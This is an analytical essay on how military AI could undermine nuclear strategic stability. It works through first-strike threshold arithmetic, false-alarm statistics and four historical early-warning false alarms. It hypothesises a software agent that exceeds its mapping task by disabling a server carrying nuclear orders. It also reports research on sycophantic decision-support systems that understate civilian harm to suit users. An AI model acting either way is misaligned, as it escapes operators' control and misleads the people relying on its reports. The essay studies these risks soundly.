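# Strategic stability and the risk of destabilising AI systems fielded by mistake

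## Strategic stability and three ways an AI system can upset it by mistake

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. The idea grew out of Cold War thinking about deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening a response that would do the attacker more harm than the attack could do it good. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In June 2025 Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* that all nine were both modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system in one of these militaries can weaken strategic stability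 even if nobody who built, bought or operated it intended this. How it could do so depends on what keeps nuclear-armed states from striking first.

### Deterrence and the force that survives

A threat to retaliate deters only if the weapons behind it can survive the opponent's first strike. In two American books published in 1946, Bernard Brodie and William Borden disagreed about what a surprise attack could achieve, as Michael Gerson recounts in his chapter of Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013). Brodie thought that atomic bombs chiefly threatened cities, and that a surprise attack made little sense if the victim could retaliate in kind. Borden expected each side to attack the other's atomic forces, and thought surprise might decide the resulting fight between air bases.

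Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons or its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns and orders its nuclear forces. Such an attack can remove the victim's second-strike capability by destroying the weapons or by cutting the links that would carry the order to fire them.

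The economist Thomas Schelling tied stability to this capability. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, he argued that the balance between two sides able to obliterate each other was stable only if neither could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back (Schelling, 1980). His arithmetic shows how much this depends on targeting. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200. Against 400 it needs more than 800, and against 800 more than 2,400. Schelling added that these figures assume an attacker who cannot see which shots have succeeded. Against 800 missiles, an attacker who could check the results of each salvo and fire again only at the survivors would need 800 missiles, then 400, then 200,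 or about 1,400 in all, which is roughly 1,000 fewer than without that information.

The same logic gives each side a reason to want its opponent to feel secure. In his foreword to the Colby and Gerson volume, Schelling recalls Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, telling the Senate that he was pleased to see the Soviet Union building retaliatory forces that could survive an attack. When some senators wondered why he did not prefer a vulnerable enemy, McNamara answered that the Soviets could not consider attacking the United States unless they thought themselves open to attack.

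Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to strike first during a confrontation. James Acton, in another chapter of Colby and Gerson, calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. A government that used a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a conventional war would upset strategic stability, but Acton would not call this crisis instability because the government did not act out of that fear.

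Writers disagree about how broadly to define strategic stability. Acton reports that Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms-control talks, found people using the term in senses that ranged from the absence of incentives to strike first or to build more weapons, to the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, to peaceful relations across a whole region or the world. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British foreign ministry of how armed forces direct their non-nuclear operations, uses a fairly broad sense, in which no state believes that it can gain a decisive advantage through force, whether by a first strike or by escalating a conflict. The narrow sense is more useful for tracing how software might lead to nuclear war, because it concerns a single decision and whatever pushes a government towards it.

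Nuclear escalation occurs when a conventional conflict grows past a threshold that at least one party regards as critical and ends in the use of nuclear weapons. SIPRI sorts escalation by intention, as is usual. In deliberate escalation, a state means to escalate, perhaps because it expects to lose a conventional war. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not anticipate that the act will cross a rival's threshold. For example, it might bomb an air-defence site and destroy a radar that the rival also needs for nuclear warning. Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as a launch that nobody in authority ordered.

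### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Two governments that both prefer peace may still end up at war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this could happen to rational players who understood their predicament. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and each further step in this reasoning adds another reason to shoot first.

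In a game Schelling built, such fears do not turn a small danger into a large one when the players are calm and fully informed, although intuition suggests that the fears would feed on each other. He gave each player 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attacked at once. He then added a known chance that each player would attack irrationally or by mistake. If that chance is 0.2 on both sides, waiting is worth 0.64 to each player and attacking 0.4, so both wait. If it is 0.8, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold in this example is 0.5. War is certain above it, but below it, worrying about the other side's worries adds nothing to the initial danger.

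Fear compounds when people act from nerves. If the householder's fright makes his trigger finger less steady and the burglar can see this, each man's fright increases the other's. Schelling found that an imperfect warning system can have the same effect on governments that are not nervous at all. Such a system can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking aircraft, and for a given amount of money and ingenuity, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to "retaliate" by mistake. Its rival can work this out and then has reason to relax its own standard of evidence. The chance of war rises on both sides even though neither government has decided to attack.

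In the symmetrical version of this model, the two sides would do best to agree to have no warning systems. Schelling recognised that this agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors cannot observe the standard of evidence used in another country's command post. He also showed that some technical improvements in warning can lead governments to choose settings that produce more false alarms. Even if AI makes early warning more accurate, it could therefore lead to more false alarms, because their number also depends on how much evidence a frightened government demands from the sensors.

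### A threshold for striking first

A simpler calculation separates the pressures. Consider a government deciding, in a crisis, whether to strike now or wait. Let p be the chance, as the government sees it, that the rival is about to attack. Let S be the cost of being struck first, and F the cost of striking first and absorbing whatever retaliation follows. If the government waits, it suffers S with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, so waiting has an expected cost of pS. If it strikes, it pays F whatever the rival had been planning. Striking looks cheaper when F is smaller than pS, which is to say when

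p > F/S.

If S is 100 and F is 90, in arbitrary units of damage, the threshold is 0.9, so the government would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking looked less damaging than waiting. If better targeting then lets it destroy more of the rival's missiles on the ground, and F falls to 40, the threshold drops to 0.4. A government that puts the chance of attack at one half would have waited before the improvement, when the expected damage was 50 from waiting and 90 from striking. After the improvement, the expected damage from striking is only 40, so striking looks better. If the government's estimate is right, half of the strikes it launched on this reasoning would start a war that the rival had not been about to begin.

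Schelling gave a general version of this comparison, which sets the odds of being attacked against the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly waiting. In the present notation those losses are F and S − F. With F at 90, the critical odds are nine to one, equivalent to the earlier probability of 0.9. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, applied a similar comparison to the US and Soviet arsenals and found no undue instability in the forces of the time. They warned that cutting the number of weapons alone might reduce stability, because the types of weapon and how each side based them mattered more than the totals.

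One side's threshold also affects the other's. When state A learns to find B's missiles, A's F falls. B knows this, so it has reason to raise its estimate of p. B may also stand to lose more by waiting, since it can't use missiles destroyed on the ground to retaliate or to improve its bargaining position, and a higher S lowers B's threshold too. With F at 90, raising S from 100 to 150 would lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6. A's purchase of better sensors has therefore given B two reasons to shoot first, and A now has to worry about B, which is the reciprocal fear again.

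The formula leaves out too much to forecast what a president would do. It omits the nuclear taboo, the widely shared norm against using these weapons even when a calculation favours it. It also omits domestic politics and doubt, such as that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in 1983 declined to report a false alarm as an attack. Time is missing too. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning, whereas China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime and would have longer to find out that p was wrong. A real government also has options besides striking and waiting, such as dispersing its bombers or telephoning its opponent. Acton, in Colby and Gerson, makes a similar complaint about the mathematical models of the Cold War, which left out emotion, bad advice and misperception, at least partly because they were hard to quantify.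 He also thinks that a frightened government is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons, in the hope of scaring its opponent into backing down, than to attempt the all-out strike that the modellers had in mind.

When someone claims that an AI system is destabilising, the formula can help classify the mechanism according to which of the quantities the system would change, and for which government.

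AI can raise p by producing a false warning of attack. A decision-support system, which gives commanders assessments, forecasts or options but does not itself act, can raise p by presenting an ambiguous troop movement as preparation for war. AI can also raise p when one country's drone or cyber program does something that another country misreads as the start of an attack. AI can lower F/S mainly by helping a state to find, follow and hit nuclear forces. SIPRI identifies the relevant targets as mobile missiles, strategic submarines and command infrastructure. It expects large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, and sees more danger for smaller forces such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan. The example's fall in F from 90 to 40 is therefore much easier to imagine for these smaller forces.

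AI could also strengthen stability. A system that distinguished missile launches from satellite launches more reliably would keep p low when nothing was wrong, and better protection for one's own missiles would keep the rival's F high. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. Under the formula, AI's effect on stability depends on what the system does and what the rival believes it does.

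### Malfunction, unforeseen effect, unauthorised action

Some states seek counterforce capability on purpose, and a lower F is the result they want. Mistakes, by contrast, fall into three kinds, which differ in where the result departs from what people intended.

A malfunction is a system's failure at its own task. For example, a classifier trained to recognise missile launches in satellite images might report an attack because of an unusual reflection that resembles nothing in its training images. The report would sharply raise p in the capital that receives it.

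An unforeseen effect occurs when the system succeeds at its task but changes a rival's behaviour in a way nobody anticipated. Suppose a navy buys a fleet of underwater drones to protect its convoys from attack submarines. The drones work well and pass every test the navy thought to run, but they also turn out to be good at following the rival's missile submarines. The rival sees that it is losing part of its second-strike capability and puts its remaining missiles on higher alert.

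An unauthorised action goes beyond what anyone approved. For example, operators might instruct a software agent only to map a military network, but the agent might also disable a server that blocks the mapping and happens to carry nuclear orders.

A rival may be unable to tell which of these has happened. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, one of the experts in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, argues that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control, and that the country under attack might struggle to tell an accident from an order. The system's owners do need to know which one happened, because the remedies differ. More accurate sonar, for example, would not fix the underwater drones and would probably make the problem worse.

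The three kinds of mistake correspond only loosely to the kinds of escalation. Unforeseen effects lead most naturally to inadvertent escalation, and malfunctions and unauthorised actions to accidental escalation. But "accidental" and "inadvertent" describe what a government meant to do, while "malfunction" describes what a machine did. The same event can therefore involve both a malfunction and a deliberate act, such as when a government launches its missiles because a faulty classifier has reported an attack.

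Older software could also cause all three kinds of trouble, but engineers produce a learned system's behaviour differently. In traditional warning software, programmers write the rules, such as raising an alarm if a certain number of objects climb from a certain region at a certain speed. After a false alarm, an investigator can look for the rule that caused it. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it is hard to recover from the weights. SIPRI lists bias, brittleness and lack of transparency among the consequences. Biased examples yield biased outputs. A brittle system can do well in trials and then fail under distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test it and the data it meets in use. Some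 such difference is almost certain in a nuclear crisis, because there are no recordings of a nuclear war to train on. Lack of transparency makes it harder for an officer to challenge an output, which worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt. SIPRI notes that machine predictions may be excellent where physical laws govern the outcome, as with a ballistic missile's landing point, but may fail where the system has to infer intentions from actions. Estimating p is largely a task of the second kind.

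### Where militaries put AI

SIPRI distinguishes three areas of military AI that could add to the risk of nuclear escalation. The most obvious is nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where AI might help to detect threats, choose targets or inform the decision to use nuclear weapons. An error in any of these tasks could directly influence the people who would give the order. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) observes that existing early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that the United States is now modernising its NC3, which makes it more urgent to decide how to bring in AI.

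The second area is the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. SIPRI's example is Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. A mistake in such a vehicle could put a nuclear weapon where it should not be without any leader acting on it, unlike a mistake in a warning centre, which a frightened leader would have to act on first.

The third way involves conventional forces, which already use AI. According to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander of the campaign against Iran, has confirmed that his forces used a variety of AI tools to process large volumes of data. He said the tools cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. In a summary of its findings, RAND's *How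 might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* warns that faster and more connected command systems, including AI, can heighten the risk of miscalculation in a crisis, and calls the current balance of trends potentially destabilising. The summary does not estimate how large the risk is.

A conventional targeting program can create nuclear danger through entanglement, the sharing of sensors, bases, missiles or command links by nuclear and conventional forces. When forces are entangled, a strike on one can look like a strike on the other. According to SIPRI, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and a strategic early-warning radar. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes attacks by uncrewed aircraft among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Just over half of the nuclear-armed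 states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that commitment does not cover drones bought for a conventional war.

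## False alarms from AI in early warning

The harm a false warning of attack can do depends on where in the warning system the error arises and who can still check it. The US system of 1980 is a good example to follow from start to finish because a Senate inquiry into two false alarms described it in unusual detail.

### From sensor to leader

Satellites are the first to detect a launch, from the heat of the rocket's exhaust. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain how the American satellites separate missiles from clutter. A telescope sweeps a line of roughly 6,000 detectors across the Earth every ten seconds. Software removes the slowly varying background and keeps only the signals above a set brightness. It compares each bright spot with the same spot ten seconds earlier and later, because a missile will usually have moved, unlike a glint of sunlight.

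Ground radars provide the next check. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) calls this second source a critical feature of the design. Satellites sense heat and radars sense solid objects, so a cloud that causes a false alarm on a satellite should not cause one on a radar. Podvig (1994) also considers two types of detector essential, and notes that the Soviet Union could not fully follow this principle because it never completed its radar network.

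The reports went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command in Colorado. Its computers analysed them and sent the results to three other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts. If anything looked ambiguous, duty officers held a "missile display conference". NORAD's commander could then call a "threat assessment conference", which brought in the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next step was a "missile attack conference", which included the president.

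By October 1980 nobody had convened a missile attack conference, but display conferences were routine. In 1979 officers held 1,544 of them over events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and another 78 over possible threats to North America. They had little time for each conference, because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one fired from a submarine can take much less.

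AI could be used at every step. A learned classifier could replace the satellite's fixed brightness threshold and ten-second comparison. In data fusion, which merges several sensors' reports into a single picture, a model could weigh satellite against radar data and give officers one probability. In the command post, a language model could summarise the evidence for officers or draft the briefing for the leader. An error in fusion would have wider effects than an error in one satellite's classifier, because it would affect everything that people see afterwards.

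### What is known about AI in warning systems

There is little public evidence that any state has done this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). He thought indirect use almost certain, through the intelligence and conventional systems that feed nuclear decisions. He also quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". Direct use is hard to distinguish from indirect use because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks connect to them or could.

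Other sources describe what officials want or analysts expect. On ChinaTalk's podcast *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire argues that AI has to be used throughout NC3, including early warning, as long as the president keeps the decision to launch. Jill Hruby, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, places NC3, including early warning, among the nuclear uses most likely to adopt AI in the near to medium term. The semi-automated detection that Agahi reports need not involve machine learning, since the satellite filter described above follows fixed rules. So it is an inference that a learned model already judges whether a flash is a missile. The dangers discussed below are also inferred from how older warning systems failed and how learned classifiers work.

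### What one alarm is worth

Militaries keep the error rates of their warning sensors secret, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack in any ten-minute window of a crisis is 1 in 100,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 windows without an attack. A year has 52,560 such windows, so the sensor would raise about five false alarms a year.

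Now imagine ten million windows. An attack occurs in 100 of them, and the sensor catches 99. It also raises about 1,000 false alarms in the rest. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent.

A sensor that catches 99 per cent of attacks can be wrong in ten out of eleven alarms, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Statisticians call the frequency of an event its base rate, and people tend to neglect it when they judge an alarm by the sensor's accuracy alone.

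If a second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, an alarm from both is much more likely to be real. The second sensor confirms 98 of the 99 real attacks and repeats only 1 in 10,000 of the 1,000 false alarms, an average of 0.1. The chance of attack when both sensors report one is then 98 / 98.1, or about 99.9 per cent. Both would raise a false alarm in the same window about once in 1,900 years.

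Suppose instead that the sensors share a fault, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms. It still confirms 98 real attacks, but it now also confirms 500 false ones:

98 / (98 + 500) ≈ 16 per cent.

The second sensor has raised the chance of attack from 9 per cent to only 16. Even a small overlap between the sensors' false alarms reduces how much the second one adds. If it repeats a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms, the chance of attack is about 49 per cent, and if it repeats a hundredth, about 91 per cent. Officers who wrongly believed the sensors independent would report 99.9 per cent to a leader when the true figure was 16. The reported figure is above even the higher of the two F/S thresholds worked out earlier, at which striking first began to look better than waiting.

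A fault that caused two or three joint false alarms every year, as this one would, should be discovered in peacetime. The worrying faults appear only in a crisis, when a rival disperses its missiles, jams radars and perhaps fires weapons nobody has seen before. Years of peacetime operation without a false alarm would therefore give little evidence about whether a system has such faults.

The chance that an alarm is real depends as much on how likely an attack was beforehand as on the sensors. In calm times, if the chance of attack in a given window were 1 in a billion, agreement between two independent sensors would raise it to only about 9 per cent. Officers who dismiss an alarm because relations are good are making a rough version of this calculation. In a crisis, they would have reason to take the same alarm more seriously.

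### How learned classifiers come to share mistakes

A common-mode failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Using sensors that work on different physical principles protects against some of these causes, but not against a fault in the software that interprets their signals.

Two classifiers, one trained on satellite images and the other on radar tracks, can make the same mistake if they learn from the same simulator. Neither can learn from a real attack, so the simulator generates launches and calculates the heat and radar echo each would produce. If it omits a type of research rocket that climbs like a submarine missile, both classifiers may mistake that rocket for a missile. If a single network reads both streams instead, one flaw in its weights can distort both results. The radar's confirmation can also depend partly on the alarm it is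 meant to check, if a satellite alarm makes the radar software accept weaker evidence.

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, accordingly lists three main factors that determine how risky a given use of AI is, including the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure. How much the errors of real warning classifiers would overlap is an open question, and the figure of one half used in the calculation is only an example.

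Learned classifiers also have their own weaknesses, most of which stem from the lack of real attacks to train on. Developers have recordings of test launches, usually of a few missiles at a time, and many recordings with no launches. Forden and his co-authors note that Russia's satellites send essentially all their raw data to the ground, which has given Russian engineers an enviable record of natural phenomena. Developers can use such a record to train a classifier to recognise clutter, but it contains no mass attack, so they have to simulate one, and the simulation includes only what they thought of. A classifier may then score well in trials by relying on some regularity of the simulation, such as noise that is too even, that is absent from real data.

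New weapons cause distribution shift. A missile with a different fuel has a different exhaust, and a gliding warhead does not follow the arc of a ballistic one. Engineers can add these weapons to the training data once they know about them, but a rival has good reason to keep them secret.

A classifier's confidence score can mislead too. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 99 per cent of the cases scored at 99 per cent are real. Because attacks are so rare, developers might train the system on a set in which half the examples are simulated attacks. A score of 99 per cent is then correct only if an attack was as likely as not before the system saw the evidence. If the chance was really 1 in 100,000, the same evidence raises it to only about 1 in 1,000, but the officer's screen still shows 99 per cent unless somebody has corrected the score.

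An adversary can also cause errors deliberately. Someone who knows how a classifier works can search for an input that fools it, such as a heat source that imitates a rocket plume, and may be able to fool two sensors at once if they share a model. A state planning an attack would want to hide its launches, while an intruder or a third country that wanted to start a war between two others might fake launches. Shanahan warns that errors from flawed models or from an adversary's manipulation could spread through connected systems without close human supervision.

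### Four false alarms

No known false alarm has involved a learned classifier. Four older ones show where warning systems go wrong and what has put them right.

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's live display showed a simulated Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Within 60 seconds officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed nothing. Officials judged the warning false in under six minutes. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo, now declassified with its covering notes as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

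Many accounts blame the false alarm on a technician who loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on papers declassified later, reports that software for testing the computers had somehow sent an attack scenario to the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the failure. NORAD officials had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but their superiors refused for lack of money. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, says that NORAD built a test facility outside its headquarters after the alarm.

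Accounts also differ on how far the forces reacted. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert and no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated. Although Brown was defending a system he was responsible for, his version is the better evidence because he wrote it within two weeks of the event and for the president alone.

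The next serious alarm came at about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. SAC also sent its bomber crews to start their engines. Its display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks.

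The fault was in a 46-cent chip. NORAD continuously sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on 6 June, recorded that the error happened again that day as engineers tried to reproduce it, and that some bomber crews started their engines a second time. NORAD switched to a backup computer and later changed the message so that it no longer looked like a warning. It also added a display so that its officers could see what it was sending to the other posts, which they previously could not.

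Sources disagree about which of these two episodes produced a well-known story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski woke at three in the morning to a telephone report of 250 missiles, followed by another of 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when a third call told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979 and Kimball to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June better, and 2,200 looks like the output of a faulty chip that wrote twos in place of zeros, but neither detail is conclusive.

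The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began with an error at the sensor. Shortly after midnight, a new satellite system called Oko reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge at the satellite control centre, reported the alarm as false. Forden and his colleagues worked out from the satellite's orbit that the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line at that moment. They infer that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the infrared sensor. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to avoid such reflections, but for a short time near the equinox that angle made them much worse.

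Petrov did not know this. Hackaday's *The False Alarm That Nearly Sparked Nuclear War* (2021) reports that he later recalled 23 minutes passing before he realised that nothing had happened. This popular account is the only source here for the duration. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to keep a satellite over the Atlantic to view the American missile fields from two very different angles.

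On 25 January 1995, Russia's early warning system raised a false alarm even though no equipment had failed. Scientists had launched a four-stage research rocket, the Black Brant XII, from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radars picked up an object whose speed, altitude and discarded parts resembled those of a US Trident submarine missile. Its path also crossed the route that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, so it might have been a warhead meant to explode at high altitude and blind the radars before a larger attack.

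Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. Forden and his colleagues believe the leaders were reassured because early-warning satellites showed no launches from the American missile fields. According to a study of the incident by Chatham House, a British policy institute, Norway had announced the launch in a letter on 21 December, but the warning never reached the radar operators. Chatham House also doubts the popular story that President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase during the alert. By one account, his officials staged that the next day.

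### Did human judgement prevent a war?

People who study false alarms often credit the officers involved. Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the warning system's electronics had produced wrong information and the people operating it had evaluated that information correctly. They also denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war.

The American officers judged well in 1979 and 1980, but their task was fairly easy. The errors entered after the sensors, and the officers had a separate line to satellites and radars that the errors had not affected. If they had seen only NORAD's processed output, they would have had to rely on noticing that the numbers looked odd. A fusion model that replaced the direct feeds with a single estimate would put officers in that position. After the June 1980 alarms, the air force told SAC's duty officer to compare the two sources under most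 conditions before alerting the crews, which suggests that it did not want to leave the check to the officer's judgment.

Petrov had much less evidence. Chatham House reports that readings from other Oko satellites agreed with the alarm, and that the console gave it the highest level of reliability. He was suspicious of that rating because he thought the system could not technically have reached it. He had no confirmation from radar, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he had spent weeks debugging the computer. Even so, he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. The case is a strong example of human judgement outperforming a classifier, although his rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles would have failed against a small surprise attack.

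Whether he prevented a war is much less certain. He reported to a headquarters, which reported to the General Staff, which would have consulted the Soviet leader. Some accounts suggest that the alarm went up this chain automatically. Chatham House believes that Soviet policy was to launch only once an attack was under way, not on a warning alone. If so, a confirmed alarm would most likely have led to a preliminary command, which would have unlocked the command system without launching anything. That would still have been dangerous in the autumn of 1983, when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

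The political setting helped in the other cases. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues in criticism summarised by the National Security Archive that American officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if tension had been higher. Hart and Goldwater noted some confusion after the officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to close the incident, but as a result the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat.

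A rival may notice such precautions and respond to them. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, a US defence official said only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards. Four good outcomes are far too few to show that officers will nearly always be right. The record shows only that people caught these errors when they had evidence from sources the fault had not affected, or when they understood the machine well enough to distrust it.

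### The case for AI in early warning

The older systems were not a safe standard for judging AI. Hart and Goldwater counted 69 evaluations of possible threats in the first half of 1980. GAO thought in 1981 that false launch reports could recur because no system can cover every exception, and its auditors told Congress in 1985 that ["the false events have not stopped"]. Supporters of AI in early warning can fairly ask why governments should keep relying on fixed thresholds and tired officers on night shifts.

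The clearest benefit of AI is better filtering of false alarms. A model trained on decades of satellite data could learn how sunlight, clouds, fires and dying satellites look from every angle, including rare alignments like that of 1983. Suppose it cut false alarms from 1 window in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 and still detected 99 per cent of attacks. In the earlier example, false alarms would fall from five a year to about one every two years, and the chance that a given alarm meant a real attack would rise from 9 to 50 per cent. Officers would waste less effort on false alarms, and leaders would have more reason to believe a real warning.

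AI could also check one sensor against another faster and more thoroughly than people can. In June 1980, it took telephone calls to establish that NORAD's messages did not match its sensor data, and software could have flagged the mismatch at once. In 1995, a system that processed both launch notices and radar tracks might have matched the rocket to Norway's letter, if someone in the Russian foreign ministry had entered it. A model could also alert operators when the sun is behind the missile fields or a sensor has begun to drift.

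The remaining benefit is more time for leaders to decide. If software needs seconds for an assessment that takes officers five minutes, the leader gains most of those five minutes to consult advisers, call the rival or wait for radar data. Shanahan, despite his worries, lists better early warning among the ways AI might strengthen stability. Hruby considers using AI for more reliable communications and decision support relatively low-risk and probably stabilising, though she wants more technical research first.

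Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, is more pessimistic. He expects AI's complexity and unpredictability to amplify NC3's existing weaknesses. History gives some support to both sides. Satellites were an earlier improvement of the same kind. According to Forden and his colleagues, they were expected to extend Soviet warning time from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. But they also produced the false alarm of 1983, soon after the Soviet military rushed them into service.

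The case for AI in early warning is strongest when a model adds a check and leaves the existing ones in place, such as a filter on one satellite or a program that looks for disagreement between sensors. The case is weaker for a model that merges data from all the sensors into one assessment, because any error then reaches every officer at once. Any extra minutes AI provides help only if leaders use them to wait. Fewer false alarms could also have a drawback, since officers who deal with dozens of doubtful warnings a year learn to doubt them. If their successors see one every two years, they will have less practice and, because of automation bias, will be more inclined to believe the machine.

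## Machine advice to commanders and leaders in a crisis

Warning systems only assess whether missiles are on their way. A government in a crisis also has to judge why a rival has moved a brigade, how the rival would react to reinforcements, and which responses are worth considering. Decision-support systems can help with all of these judgements. Their users keep the authority to choose, but the software can still influence the choice through the facts it shows, the options it lists and the speed of its answers.

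### How advice shapes a choice

Suppose an intelligence staff receives 5,000 reports in a day, and software condenses them into two pages. Forty of the reports describe missile launchers leaving a rival's garrison, and three mention that the same brigade holds an exercise every October. If the summary omits those three, its reader will overestimate the chance that the rival is about to attack, even if every sentence in the summary is true. The reader could find the omission only by going through the original reports, and the staff bought the software to avoid that work.

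The software may also slant its answers to suit the person asking. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this fault, known as sycophancy, among those that researchers have observed in advanced AI models in experiments. Their example is a system that understates civilian harm because a higher estimate would complicate the mission. In a crisis, an officer who asks for signs that the rival is preparing to attack might get a more alarming answer than one who asks what the rival is doing.

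Lists of options narrow a choice in a different way. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine analysts asking a system to find and rank targets. It combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks one and asks how to strike it. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead, but the one available munition has a larger blast radius. The officers then weigh the extra harm against the chance that the target escapes.

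People make every decision in this scenario, and nothing malfunctions. But the discussion has moved from choosing a target to choosing a munition, and nobody has asked the system whether to strike at all. The system ranks options by military value and civilian harm, so if the target is a radar that the rival also needs for nuclear warning, an officer has to think of that unprompted.

Speed makes machine advice harder to check. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the war with Iran. That is about one every four minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, but it gives an idea of how many reviewers a headquarters would need. Fast advice also arrives before slower evidence, such as a reply from the rival's embassy.

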